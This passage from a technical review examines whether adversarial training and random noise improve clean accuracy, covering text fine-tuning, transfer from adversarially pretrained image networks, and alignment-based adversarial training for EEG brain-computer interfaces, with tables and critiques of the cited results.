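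Random noise and adversarial attacks may therefore help in different ways. In a classifier trained with few labels, attacks find the places where the decision boundary runs too close to the data, and random noise mostly misses them. A model that learns to write answers from a small set of examples risks copying their wording and length, and any perturbation may be enough to discourage that.

A small result from 2026 also suggests that fine-tuning can do without the attack. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry for a task on separating the logic of an argument from its content. A version with FreeLB and one with a less computationally demanding penalty based on the KL divergence both scored 57.53, and the team dropped FreeLB from its larger model because of the computation it required. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*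 (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attacks on embeddings as a defence, training models to resist prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Any gain on ordinary tasks would be a side effect.

### Why no second set of layers?

None of the text methods needs AdvProp's auxiliary layers. One reason is that text transformers, like image transformers, use layer normalisation rather than batch normalisation. This can't be the whole reason, because the vision transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues still lost a little accuracy when clean and attacked images shared all its parameters. Conversely, FLAG improved networks that do use batch normalisation.

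Kong and colleagues conjecture that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the inputs are discrete. No other words lie between the embeddings of two words, so a model can keep its prediction constant around each embedding without getting any real text wrong. Jain and colleagues found that at the noise levels they used in training, no token in a sample of 5,200 texts ended up closer to the embedding of a different token than to its own. Photographs have no such gaps, and a perturbation can wipe out a faint texture that helps to identify the object.

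Kong and colleagues tested the conjecture by adding Gaussian noise to the discrete features of a small citation graph. Training with FGSM helped on the original features but began to hurt as the noise grew. This result fits the conjecture, but the noise also obscures some of the useful signal, which would make the same attack more harmful whether or not the features were discrete. Virtual adversarial training on CIFAR-10 contradicts the strong form of the conjecture, because it improved accuracy on continuous pixels with all the labels available.

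The amount of data is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning adjusts hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand sentences, and FreeLB's largest gains were on small tasks. Jain and colleagues have direct evidence of a kind that is missing for AdvProp. When they trained with noise, the model's loss was higher on its training data and slightly lower on a different instruction dataset, as one would expect from less overfitting. But attacks and noise can also help when labelled data is plentiful. On DBpedia, a task of sorting Wikipedia articles by topic with 560,000 labelled examples, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow reduced the error from 0.90% to 0.79% with attacks and to 0.85% with noise.

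The results also depend on the purpose of the training. Researchers studying robust image classifiers usually fix the perturbation budget in advance, often at 8/255, and accept the resulting clean accuracy. There is no agreed standard for an imperceptible change to an embedding, so researchers working on text and graphs can choose the budget that gives the best validation score. If training on an attack only lowers that score, they can weaken the attack until it no longer does, which makes large losses much less likely to appear in their results.

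## Transfer experiments: pretraining on attacked images

In 2020, Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained image networks often transfer to other tasks better than ordinary ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. This was unexpected because, among ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. A ResNet-50 they trained only on attacked images, with an L2 budget of 3, scored 62.8% on ImageNet, 13 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. When both networks were given a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained one scored 94.8% and the ordinary one 79.6%.

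Researchers usually call networks pretrained on attacked images "robust". These experiments use attacked images only in pretraining and clean images for training on the target task. Results are accuracy on clean images unless stated otherwise.

### Fixed features and full retraining

Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two WideResNets, versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained robust versions with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, using three attack steps, and transferred all the networks to 12 datasets. For each dataset they searched for the best architecture, learning rate and (for robust networks) budget. They then repeated the best combination ten times with new random seeds and averaged the results.

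| Target dataset | Fixed features, ordinary → robust | All weights retrained, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% → 81.16% | 86.20% → 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% → 95.50% | 97.72% → 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% → 51.35% | 91.37% → 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% → 44.24% | 86.19% → 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% → 69.32% | 88.61% → 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% → 58.80% | 63.90% → 64.97% |
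| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% → 92.54% | 94.85% → 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% → 50.75% | 75.90% → 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% → 85.16% | 86.54% → 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% → 92.05% | 97.13% → 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% → 92.08% | 94.43% → 94.36% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% → 70.38% | 76.11% → 77.05% |

With fixed features, the average gain is 5.2 points, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of it. Retraining all the weights reduces the average gain to 0.8 points, and on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets the difference is not statistically significant. The drop would be expected if the robust networks start with more suitable features, since full retraining lets an ordinary network replace features that don't suit the new task.

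Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let batch normalisation update its statistics on the target images for both ordinary and robust networks, so the "fixed" features were not completely fixed.

### An extra setting to tune

The robust networks had an advantage in the search because Salman and colleagues could choose among up to 36 of them (four architectures with nine budgets each) but only four ordinary ones. New random seeds reduce the effect of luck in the transfer step but not in pretraining, since all ten runs seem to have started from the same pretrained network. If nine networks differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the search alone could produce a gain of half a point, but not gains of 14 or 21 points.

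The widest network raises a more serious doubt. With fixed features, it scored 79.8% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary pretraining and 89.9% after pretraining with an attack budget of 0.01. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, that budget changes each value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Such a small attack seems unlikely to add ten points, and in the other three architectures it changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. The widest network's accuracy also rose on other datasets, for example from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food. The ordinary version of this network may have differed from the robust ones in some way unrelated to attacks, or its training may simply have gone badly.

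This matters because the widest network produced most of the best robust results. Without it, the best remaining robust network still beats the best remaining ordinary one by 13.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.5 on CIFAR-100. But on the other ten datasets, the average gain with fixed features falls from 2.7 points to 0.8, with losses on Flowers and SUN397. The gains on Aircraft are the most consistent, with all three smaller architectures improving by 2.7 to 4.6 points at their best budget.

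The odd network also weakens a finding about width. Salman and colleagues report that robust networks keep improving as they get wider, while ordinary ones level off or get worse. On CIFAR-10 with fixed features, the three widths of ResNet-50 scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5% after adversarial training with a budget of 3, and 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% after ordinary training. The drop from 81.3% to 79.8% comes from the odd network, although they cite earlier work that also found that width hurts the transfer of ordinary networks.

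### Accuracy on ImageNet still matters

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy both help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness while lowering ImageNet accuracy. If so, networks trained with the same budget should again show the usual link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer. The team trained six more architectures with a budget of 3 and retrained all the weights on each target dataset. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1% and explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary versions of the same architectures. The link was also stronger on CIFAR-100 and slightly stronger on Caltech-256, but weaker on the other four datasets reported.

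The same figures show that a large budget helps on some target datasets and hurts on others, a result that doesn't depend on choosing a budget for each dataset. The robust version beat the ordinary one in all six architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but lost in all six on Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets. For DenseNet-161, the most accurate of the six, the robust version scored 88.7% against the ordinary version's 86.5% on CIFAR-100, but 91.9% against 94.6% on Pets.

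With fixed features, the widest network transferred best with a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but with 0.25 or less on each of the other ten datasets. At those small budgets, its ImageNet accuracy was within a point of the ordinary network's. So the original puzzle of why a much less accurate network transfers better mainly concerns CIFAR.

### Image resolution

Salman and colleagues think large budgets work well on CIFAR because its images are only 32 pixels wide. A robust network learns to ignore changes smaller than its budget $\varepsilon$. In their example, an image's class depends on a single pixel, which is 0 for one class and $\delta$ for the other. An ordinary network can separate the classes however small $\delta$ is, but a robust one may treat them as the same if $\delta$ is below $\varepsilon$. Tasks that depend on fine details should therefore need a small budget.

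Enlarging two images increases the L2 distance between them. The transfer experiments use CIFAR images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide. If each pixel became a 7-by-7 block, every squared difference would appear 49 times, so the distance would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$. A perturbation budget of 3 on the enlarged image would then correspond to about 0.43 on the original.

To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The table compares some of their results for ResNet-50 with fixed features after ordinary pretraining and after pretraining on attacked images with a budget of 3.

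| Target dataset | Original images, ordinary → robust | Shrunk and enlarged, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% → 94.8% | 79.6% → 94.8% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% → 39.3% | 15.9% → 28.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% → 87.4% | 56.6% → 78.9% |
| Food | 65.5% → 58.9% | 36.5% → 46.5% |
| Pets | 90.9% → 82.5% | 54.0% → 69.4% |
| SUN397 | 54.7% → 49.3% | 23.6% → 33.9% |

On four of these datasets, shrinking the images took the same robust network from worse than the ordinary one to at least ten percentage points better. Resolution therefore accounts for much of the difference between CIFAR and the other datasets. When all the weights were retrained, the gains on the shrunken images were again much smaller. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 82.2% to 85.9%, while accuracy on Food and Pets fell slightly.

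A simpler explanation than the one about distances between classes is that the robust network may just cope better with blurred input, because it never relied on fine detail. Shrinking and enlarging a photograph blurs it, and the ordinary network had learned from sharp photographs. On Pets, the blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 37 points and the robust network's by 13. Salman and colleagues call their own evidence for the resolution hypothesis inconclusive.

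### Few labelled images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of target data in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They kept the early layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust ones fixed, and retrained the last few blocks of layers on between 100 images and the full training set. They averaged 5 to 20 runs for training sets of up to 25,600 images, but used single runs for full datasets. The robust network in the table had an L2 budget of 3. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

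| Target images | CIFAR-10, ordinary → robust | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5% → 51.9% | 8.0% → 8.5% | 23.5% → 37.9% | 34.3% → 51.8% |
| 400 | 66.8% → 71.7% | 18.6% → 21.7% | 37.3% → 62.0% | 52.5% → 71.7% |
| 1,600 | 79.7% → 83.8% | 37.9% → 45.6% | 62.1% → 77.8% | 74.1% → 85.0% |
| 6,400 | 87.3% → 90.9% | 62.3% → 66.1% | 82.6% → 90.5% | 86.7% → 93.6% |
| 25,600 | 93.9% → 94.9% | 75.1% → 75.7% | 92.2% → 94.4% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
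| All | 95.4% → 95.9% | 78.5% → 79.2% | 95.3% → 96.0% | 98.1% → 98.4% |

On SVHN, the robust network did as well with 400 images as the ordinary one did with 1,600. With all the data, the gaps between the two networks shrank to less than a percentage point. Transfer also no longer helped on some datasets, since a network trained from random weights reached 96.5% on SVHN and 99.0% on KMNIST, better than either pretrained network.

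The pattern looks like that of a regulariser. But scarce data also leaves an ordinary network less able to replace unsuitable features, which would produce the same pattern. All six of Utrera and colleagues' target datasets also have low resolution, so the results can't show whether scarcity would be enough by itself. Salman and colleagues' figures suggest it wouldn't. Flowers, Pets and DTD have only 2,040 to 3,760 training images each, at higher resolution, and with fixed features the robust networks gained at most 0.2 points on them.

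Shafahi and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained with an L∞ budget of 5 transferred worse to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues reply that an L2 budget of 3 does better. But the choice of norm can't be the whole explanation. When Utrera and colleagues used all the data, their own network with an L∞ budget of 4/255 slightly beat the ordinary one on both datasets, though the one with 8/255 did worse on both. Salman and colleagues' L∞-trained ResNet-50s beat ordinary ones on both datasets at every budget from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Details of the fine-tuning probably matter as well.

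### Blur, noise and shape

If robust networks transfer well to CIFAR because they tolerate blur, then ordinary training on blurred photographs should help too. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* tested this by training a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on ImageNet photographs that were either blurred or shrunk and enlarged again, but not attacked. Transfer to CIFAR-10 with fixed features improved, while robust accuracy on ImageNet fell.

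The main measure in that paper is target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for an ordinary network. A network that drops from 70% to 60% on ImageNet and stays at 80% on CIFAR-10 therefore scores a gain of 10 points without improving on either. But the appendix also gives target accuracy alone. Most of the individual changes to training, including blur, random noise and stronger weight decay, could beat ordinary training on that measure, and some beat adversarial training. Rotating or shifting the images made no clear difference to transfer. The gains in target accuracy are fairly strong evidence that a network can transfer better to CIFAR-10 without becoming robust, though the only other transfer the paper tested was from CIFAR-10 to SVHN.

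Utrera and colleagues compared pretraining on attacked images with pretraining on images altered by random noise, both at an L2 budget of 3. Noise improved transfer to all six datasets, but less than attacks did. A one-step attack helped almost as much as a twenty-step one. Noise this faint hardly alters a photograph, so stronger noise might have narrowed the gap. Noise lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 74.0%, while the twenty-step attack lowered it to 57.9%.

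Robust networks may also transfer better because they rely more on shape than on texture. Without any fine-tuning, Utrera and colleagues' robust network scored 20.1% on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, while the ordinary one scored 11.4%. But Salman and colleagues also tried networks trained directly on repainted photographs, which should teach them to ignore texture. These transferred worse than robust networks on every dataset they compared, so ignoring texture is evidently not enough to match robust networks.

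Utrera and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training image counted for more, to find the training images that most affect each prediction. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. They argue that this helps to explain the robust network's better transfer. The matching labels could equally be a consequence of the better transfer, since a network whose features group images by class will have both.

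### Detection and segmentation

Salman and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50s for object detection on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a smaller detection dataset, and for segmentation, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, on COCO. The best robust network beat the ordinary one at all three tasks. They tried twelve robust networks on VOC and three on COCO, but only one ordinary network on each, so picking the best result again gave the robust networks an advantage.

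The ordinary network was also a slightly weak baseline. The detection software came with settings tuned for a different version of ResNet-50, and that version scored 0.07 points higher on COCO detection than the best robust network. On the other two tasks, the best robust networks still scored higher.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, retrained four of the same robust ResNet-50s, with L2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, on COCO and on the segmentation dataset ADE20K. Accuracy on clean images fell as the budget rose. This agrees with the results on high-resolution classification datasets, where only small budgets helped, and with Chen and colleagues' finding that starting their detectors with a classifier pretrained with AdvProp gave no lasting benefit.

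### Does robustness survive the transfer?

A robust starting point can improve clean accuracy on a new task without making the new model hard to fool. With fixed features there is a reason to expect some protection to remain. If an attack can move the features by at most $\kappa$ in the L2 norm, and the new final layer scores classes $a$ and $b$ with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the attack can change the gap between the two scores by at most

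$$\kappa\,\|w_a - w_b\|_2.$$

Retraining the earlier layers on clean images removes the limit on $\kappa$, because the loss no longer keeps the features stable. Utrera and colleagues report that Shafahi and colleagues saw robustness decline as they fine-tuned more layers.

Yamada and Otani studied resistance to ordinary corruptions instead of attacks. They measured what share of its clean score a model loses on corrupted test images. They first tested ResNet-50s made resistant to corruption by special data augmentation. With the pretrained layers frozen, the best of these lost 16% of its COCO detection score to noise, compared with 36% for an ordinary ResNet-50. After full retraining, the resistant networks still had an advantage in detection and segmentation, but on CIFAR-10 the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least. A small Swin Transformer, pretrained without special augmentation, lost the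 least in detection and segmentation, so architecture mattered more than augmentation.

The order of the four adversarially trained networks reversed after transfer. The network with the smallest budget lost the least to corruption on ImageNet but the most after full retraining on COCO and ADE20K. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer. Their figures support only the narrower claim that resistance to corruption on ImageNet does not predict resistance on the new task. The networks with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their scores, but they also started from lower clean scores. A detector that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40% of its score, more than the 35% lost by one that falls from 30 to 19.5, but it is still better on corrupted images.

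### Comparison with newer pretrained networks

The 2020 studies compared robust ResNets with ordinary ResNets trained on the same photographs. Many more pretrained networks are now available, including some trained on far larger collections and self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, including Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Five of the networks were adversarially pretrained. The others included networks trained on labelled photographs, self-supervised networks such as MAE and DINO, and networks trained with CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions.

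Unlike Salman and colleagues, the study also used attacked images during fine-tuning, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. It ranked the resulting models on clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions, weighting each equally.

| Fine-tuning | Best rank of a robust network |
|---|---|
| New final layer only, 50 epochs | 1st |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 1st |
| All weights, 50 epochs | 9th |

In the first two settings, robust networks took the top three places. With 50 epochs of full retraining, a ConvNeXt, which is a modern convolutional network, came first. It had been pretrained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-22k, a much larger set of labelled photographs. A ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP came fourth. The top total score after 50 epochs of full retraining was 53% higher than after training only a final layer and 61% higher than after five epochs of full retraining.

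As in 2020, robust pretraining was most useful when the later training could change the network least. But accuracy on clean images counts for only a fifth of the ranking, and every model was fine-tuned adversarially, so the study doesn't show which network would have the best clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. All five robust networks also learned from the standard ImageNet set, while the CLIP networks learned from collections such as LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images. A robust network pretrained on that much data might rank higher.

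The study also casts some doubt on the idea that robust networks benefit especially from size. With 50 epochs of full retraining, increasing network size from 25–30 million parameters to 80–90 million raised the average score by 12% for robust pretraining and by 43% for ordinary supervised pretraining. The paper attributes the smaller increase to the fact that the medium-sized robust networks already did well and had less room to improve.

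## EEG experiments: aligning the recordings before the attack

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recordings of brain activity into commands for a device, such as a wheelchair or a program for spelling out words. Most non-surgical BCIs use EEG, which is cheap and portable. Researchers mainly test them on two kinds of task. In motor imagery, people imagine moving a part of the body, such as the left or right hand, and the classifier identifies which one from changes in their brain rhythms. The other kind uses event-related potentials (ERPs), which are brief brain responses to a stimulus. For example, a speller can flash letters one after another and detect the response that follows the letter the user wants.

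The classifier receives one trial at a time, which is a labelled stretch of signal from all the electrodes, usually a few seconds long or less. Each trial takes up a volunteer's time and concentration, so datasets are small. The five public datasets that Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, used are typical:

| Task | People | Classes | Electrodes | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 10 | 6 | 60 | 480 |
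| Motor imagery | 9 | 4 | 22 | 576 |
| Motor imagery | 14 | 2 | 15 | 160 |
| ERP, healthy people | 10 | 2 | 16 | 1,728 |
| ERP, patients with ALS | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4,200 |

The four-class dataset, BCI Competition IV 2a, is a common benchmark. Each trial contains 22,000 numbers (four seconds of signal from 22 electrodes at 250 samples per second), and each person provided only 576 trials, over two days. ImageNet has more than 2,000 times as many training examples.

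The recordings also vary between people, whose brains differ in anatomy, and from day to day in the same person. According to *Reducing calibration time in motor imagery-based BCIs by data alignment* (2022), the distribution of the data can differ greatly even within a session. A network can therefore overfit to chance details of a few hundred trials or to features that hold only on the day of the recording. More trials from the same day would help with the first problem but not the second. If attacked inputs act as a regulariser, they should also help with the first, but there is no obvious reason they should help with the second.

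### Two benchmarks with lower clean accuracy

The first systematic tests found no gain in accuracy on benign samples. *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared five defences based on adversarial training, using three datasets, three networks and three attacks. Plain adversarial training worked well as a defence, but the extra penalties that image researchers add to it did not work well on EEG. *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) compared several kinds of defence. *PAT* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) points out that both studies found that defences often lowered accuracy on benign samples.

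EEG data is very scarce, yet accuracy still fell, which counts against the simplest version of the regularisation argument, that attacked inputs help whenever data is scarce. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* attributes the drop to attacked samples polluting the training data, but that does not explain why similar samples improved text classifiers. The staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues suggests another possible explanation, that a small dataset makes the harm worse when the robust function is complicated.

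### Euclidean alignment

Euclidean alignment, which He and Wu proposed in 2020, tries to remove some of the differences between recordings before training starts. Take a set of $N$ trials from one person or session, and write each trial as a matrix $X_n$ with one row per electrode and one column per time point. The method computes the average spatial covariance of the trials and uses it to transform each one:

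$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^\top, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2}X_n$$

The average covariance of the transformed trials is then $\bar{R}^{-1/2}\bar{R}\,\bar{R}^{-1/2} = I$, the identity matrix. On average, every electrode has the same power and no two are correlated. The calculation needs no labels, so it also works on a new session that the classifier must decode.

Suppose there are two electrodes, and that on Monday the average covariance per time point is

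$$\bar{R} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{R}^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(Dividing by the number of time points changes only the overall scale.) The electrodes mostly rise and fall together. Their shared activity, along the direction $(1, 1)$, has variance 4, while their difference, along $(1, -1)$, has variance 1. Alignment halves the shared part and leaves the difference unchanged, so a reading of $(2, 2)$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and a reading of $(1, -1)$ stays the same.

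On Tuesday, better contact with the scalp doubles every reading. The same brain activity that gave $(2, 2)$ now gives $(4, 4)$, which a network trained on Monday's data might misread. But Tuesday's covariance is four times as large, so its transformation matrix is half as large, and the aligned reading is again $(1, 1)$.

Alignment can't remove every change. If someone swapped the two electrodes on Tuesday, the covariance matrix in this example would be the same as on Monday, and the aligned signals would still be swapped. In general, if the second session is a linear mixture of the first, the two can still differ by a rotation after alignment.

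The effect of alignment also depends on the earlier processing. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment* describes a test in which EEGNet, a compact convolutional network for EEG, had to distinguish imagined left-hand and right-hand movements in people it had not trained on. It scored 49.3% on raw signals, 48.0% with alignment alone and 66.3% with alignment after a filter removed frequencies outside 8 to 30 Hz. The test did not include filtering without alignment, so it shows that alignment needs the filter but not how much alignment adds. An outside evaluation by Junqueira and colleagues, cited in the same paper, provides better evidence. When a network had to work across people, alignment improved average accuracy for every model and dataset they evaluated.

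### Why alignment might change the effect of an attack

Alignment also changes what an attack of a given size can do. In Monday's data, each electrode has variance 2.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.58, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 standard deviations lets the attacker move each reading by up to 0.079. Moving the two readings by this much in opposite directions shifts the signal by 0.112 along $(1, -1)$, which is 11% of the standard deviation in that direction. Moving them together shifts it by the same distance along $(1, 1)$, where the standard deviation is larger, so the shift is less than 6% of it. After alignment, both figures are 7%.

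Without alignment, the attack most affects the directions where the signal is weakest. This could matter a lot for motor imagery, because imagining a hand movement changes the balance between the two sides of the brain, and that change may be a weak signal when neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. Under the threshold rule for linear classifiers, adversarial training discards features weaker than the attack. Alignment may preserve some of these features by making them stronger relative to the attack budget. One could test this explanation by leaving the data unaligned and giving each direction its own attack budget.

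### Alignment-based adversarial training

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps in ABAT. They align the trials from each session, attack the aligned trials with FGSM or PGD, and train the network on the results. At test time, they align the new session with its own average covariance. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the signal and $\bar{R}$ belongs to the session that $X$ comes from, the objective is

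$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon s} L\left(\theta,\; \bar{R}^{-1/2}X + \delta,\; y\right)\right].$$

This is pure adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers. In the image studies, that combination nearly always lowered clean accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested ABAT on five datasets of motor imagery and event-related potentials, using three convolutional networks (EEGNet, ShallowCNN and DeepCNN), and repeated each experiment three times. In their main experiments, they trained a network on some of a person's recordings and tested it on later blocks or sessions from the same person. The table gives results for EEGNet on four-class motor imagery.

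| Training of EEGNet on aligned trials | Clean accuracy | Change from alignment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.79% | – |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 71.08% | +1.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 68.92% | −0.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 65.46% | −4.3 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 73.28% | +3.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 67.48% | −2.3 |

Ordinary training without alignment gave 60.78%. The best version of ABAT improved on this by 12.5 points, 9.0 from alignment and 3.5 from the attacks. The paper says the improvement holds regardless of the size of the perturbation. In this table, this holds only relative to the unaligned network, because training with the larger perturbations did worse than alignment alone.

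Without alignment, FGSM training lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, to 56.71%. With alignment, its effect ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 4.3, so alignment did not prevent losses when the attack was too strong. Weak attacks worked better here, as they did on ImageNet, where the smallest networks did best with the smallest perturbation budgets.

A gain of 3.5 points is about ten more correct answers in a session of 288 trials. With so few trials, one person's accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points. Averaging over nine people reduces this to about one point, so the gain from PGD is probably real, but the 1.3 points from FGSM could easily be chance. The three repeats only average out differences in the random starting weights, because the people and the test trials stay the same.

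Chen and colleagues also report that ABAT was effective for online classification across sessions and with pretrained classifiers. Online use is a harder test of alignment because trials arrive one by one, and the system has to estimate the average covariance from those received so far. One of their tables repeats the baseline figures for DeepCNN in the row for FGSM training at ε = 0.01. This is probably a copying error, so the row can't be used as evidence for or against the method.

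### The choice of ε and the missing noise control

Chen and colleagues describe no validation set and no rule for choosing ε. The 73.28% figure is therefore the best of several test results, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than a user should expect. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because accuracy fell steadily as the FGSM budget grew, and the smallest PGD budget also did better than the largest. Such a regular pattern would be less likely if the ranking were mostly chance. But someone who had to choose a budget in advance might well pick 0.03 or 0.05 and get lower accuracy than with alignment alone.

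They did not compare the attacks with random noise either. For image classifiers and language models, noise sometimes worked as well as an attack, so the comparison would be useful here too. It would have to include much stronger noise than the attack, as a rough calculation shows. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, an attack shifts the output of a linear unit by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 22{,}000$ independent inputs of standard deviation 1 and weights of equal size $m$, the output has standard deviation $m\sqrt{22{,}000}$, so the shift in standard deviations is

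$$\varepsilon\sqrt{22{,}000} \approx 148\,\varepsilon,$$

or about 1.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Random noise of the same size would typically move the output by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the network would hardly notice. EEG values are strongly correlated, so the real numbers will differ, but the gap should still be very large.

The calculation also suggests why such small budgets can do harm. ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a 0–1 scale, so a budget of 0.01 standard deviations would be about 0.6 steps out of 255, and 0.05 would be about 3 steps. ABAT's largest budget is therefore within the range AdvProp used, and its most successful one is below it.

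### The exception for event-related potentials

In one exception to the usual pattern, found in the event-related-potential data, alignment lowered accuracy and adversarial training without alignment raised it slightly. Adversarial training therefore does not always require aligned data to improve accuracy.

Alignment does not always harm this kind of task. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment* lists an earlier study in which it raised accuracy on event-related potentials from 64.6% to 68.8%. That study transferred a simpler classifier between people, so alignment had more variation to remove. When a network is trained and tested on the same person, the covariances may already be similar, but whitening still gives every direction the same power. It therefore amplifies the weakest directions most, including any that contain little but noise. For a brief response with a fairly fixed shape, the harm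 from amplified noise could outweigh the benefit of alignment.

### Adding ordinary augmentation

*Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025), a later benchmark from the same laboratory, added ordinary data augmentation to alignment and adversarial training. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment*, whose author co-wrote the benchmark, reports that combining all three further improved both accuracy and robustness.

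An improvement in clean accuracy is less surprising here, since augmentation is designed to produce one. The attacks may have added little, as they did for Chiang and colleagues' image transformer when it already used strong augmentation. Comparing the EEG combination with alignment and augmentation alone would show whether the attacks helped.

### Where alignment was not enough

*SAFE* is from the same group as ABAT, but its results give less support to the idea that alignment solves the problem. Jia and colleagues aligned each person's data for every method they compared. They tested EEGNet on people who were not in the training set and averaged the results over five runs. One baseline was adversarial training with FGSM at a budget of 0.03 standard deviations. The figures are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally.

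| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 6 classes | 38.85% | 29.27% | −9.6 |
| Motor imagery, 4 classes | 50.84% | 51.15% | +0.3 |
| Motor imagery, 2 classes | 77.46% | 74.90% | −2.6 |
| ERP, healthy people | 80.77% | 79.19% | −1.6 |
| ERP, patients with ALS | 70.84% | 69.55% | −1.3 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, even though the data was aligned. Jia and colleagues did not try a budget of 0.01, so these results do not directly contradict the best ABAT result. At 0.03, ABAT with FGSM had also lost 0.9 points on the four-class data. Testing on new people is also harder than testing on new sessions from the same person, which may change the best budget.

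Average accuracy on the four-class data rose by 0.3 points, which is no evidence of a benefit given how much the results varied between people. Accuracy rose for four of the nine people and fell for the other five. One person's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 51.8%, while another's fell from 69.2% to 62.2%.

The rest of the experiment hints at the cause of the losses. *SAFE* uses federated learning, in which each person's data stays on a separate machine and a server combines the weights of the networks trained there. Its batch normalisation layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of eight trials at test time, instead of stored averages, and each machine keeps its own affine parameters during training. Some versions also add a small worst-case change to the weights during training. Jia and colleagues switched these parts on and off for two of the datasets. In each pair of numbers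 below, the first is for training on clean trials and the second is for training on attacked ones.

| Network | Motor imagery, 6 classes | ERP, healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard batch normalisation | 35.53% → 26.11% | 77.15% → 79.19% |
| Batch-specific normalisation | 42.27% → 40.71% | 81.23% → 80.44% |
| Batch-specific normalisation and weight changes | 41.89% → 41.86% | 81.66% → 81.62% |

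On motor imagery, batch-specific normalisation reduced the accuracy lost by training on attacked trials from 9.4 points to 1.6. Adding the weight changes eliminated the loss. The mismatch hypothesis offers one explanation. *SAFE* trains only on attacked trials, so standard normalisation layers would store the statistics of attacked signals and then apply them to clean ones, whereas batch-specific layers compute new statistics from the clean test trials. But the new statistics also adapt the network to a new person, and the affine parameters changed at the same time, so the EEG experiment does not separate the effect of the statistics from that of the affine parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, the affine parameters mattered most for clean accuracy.

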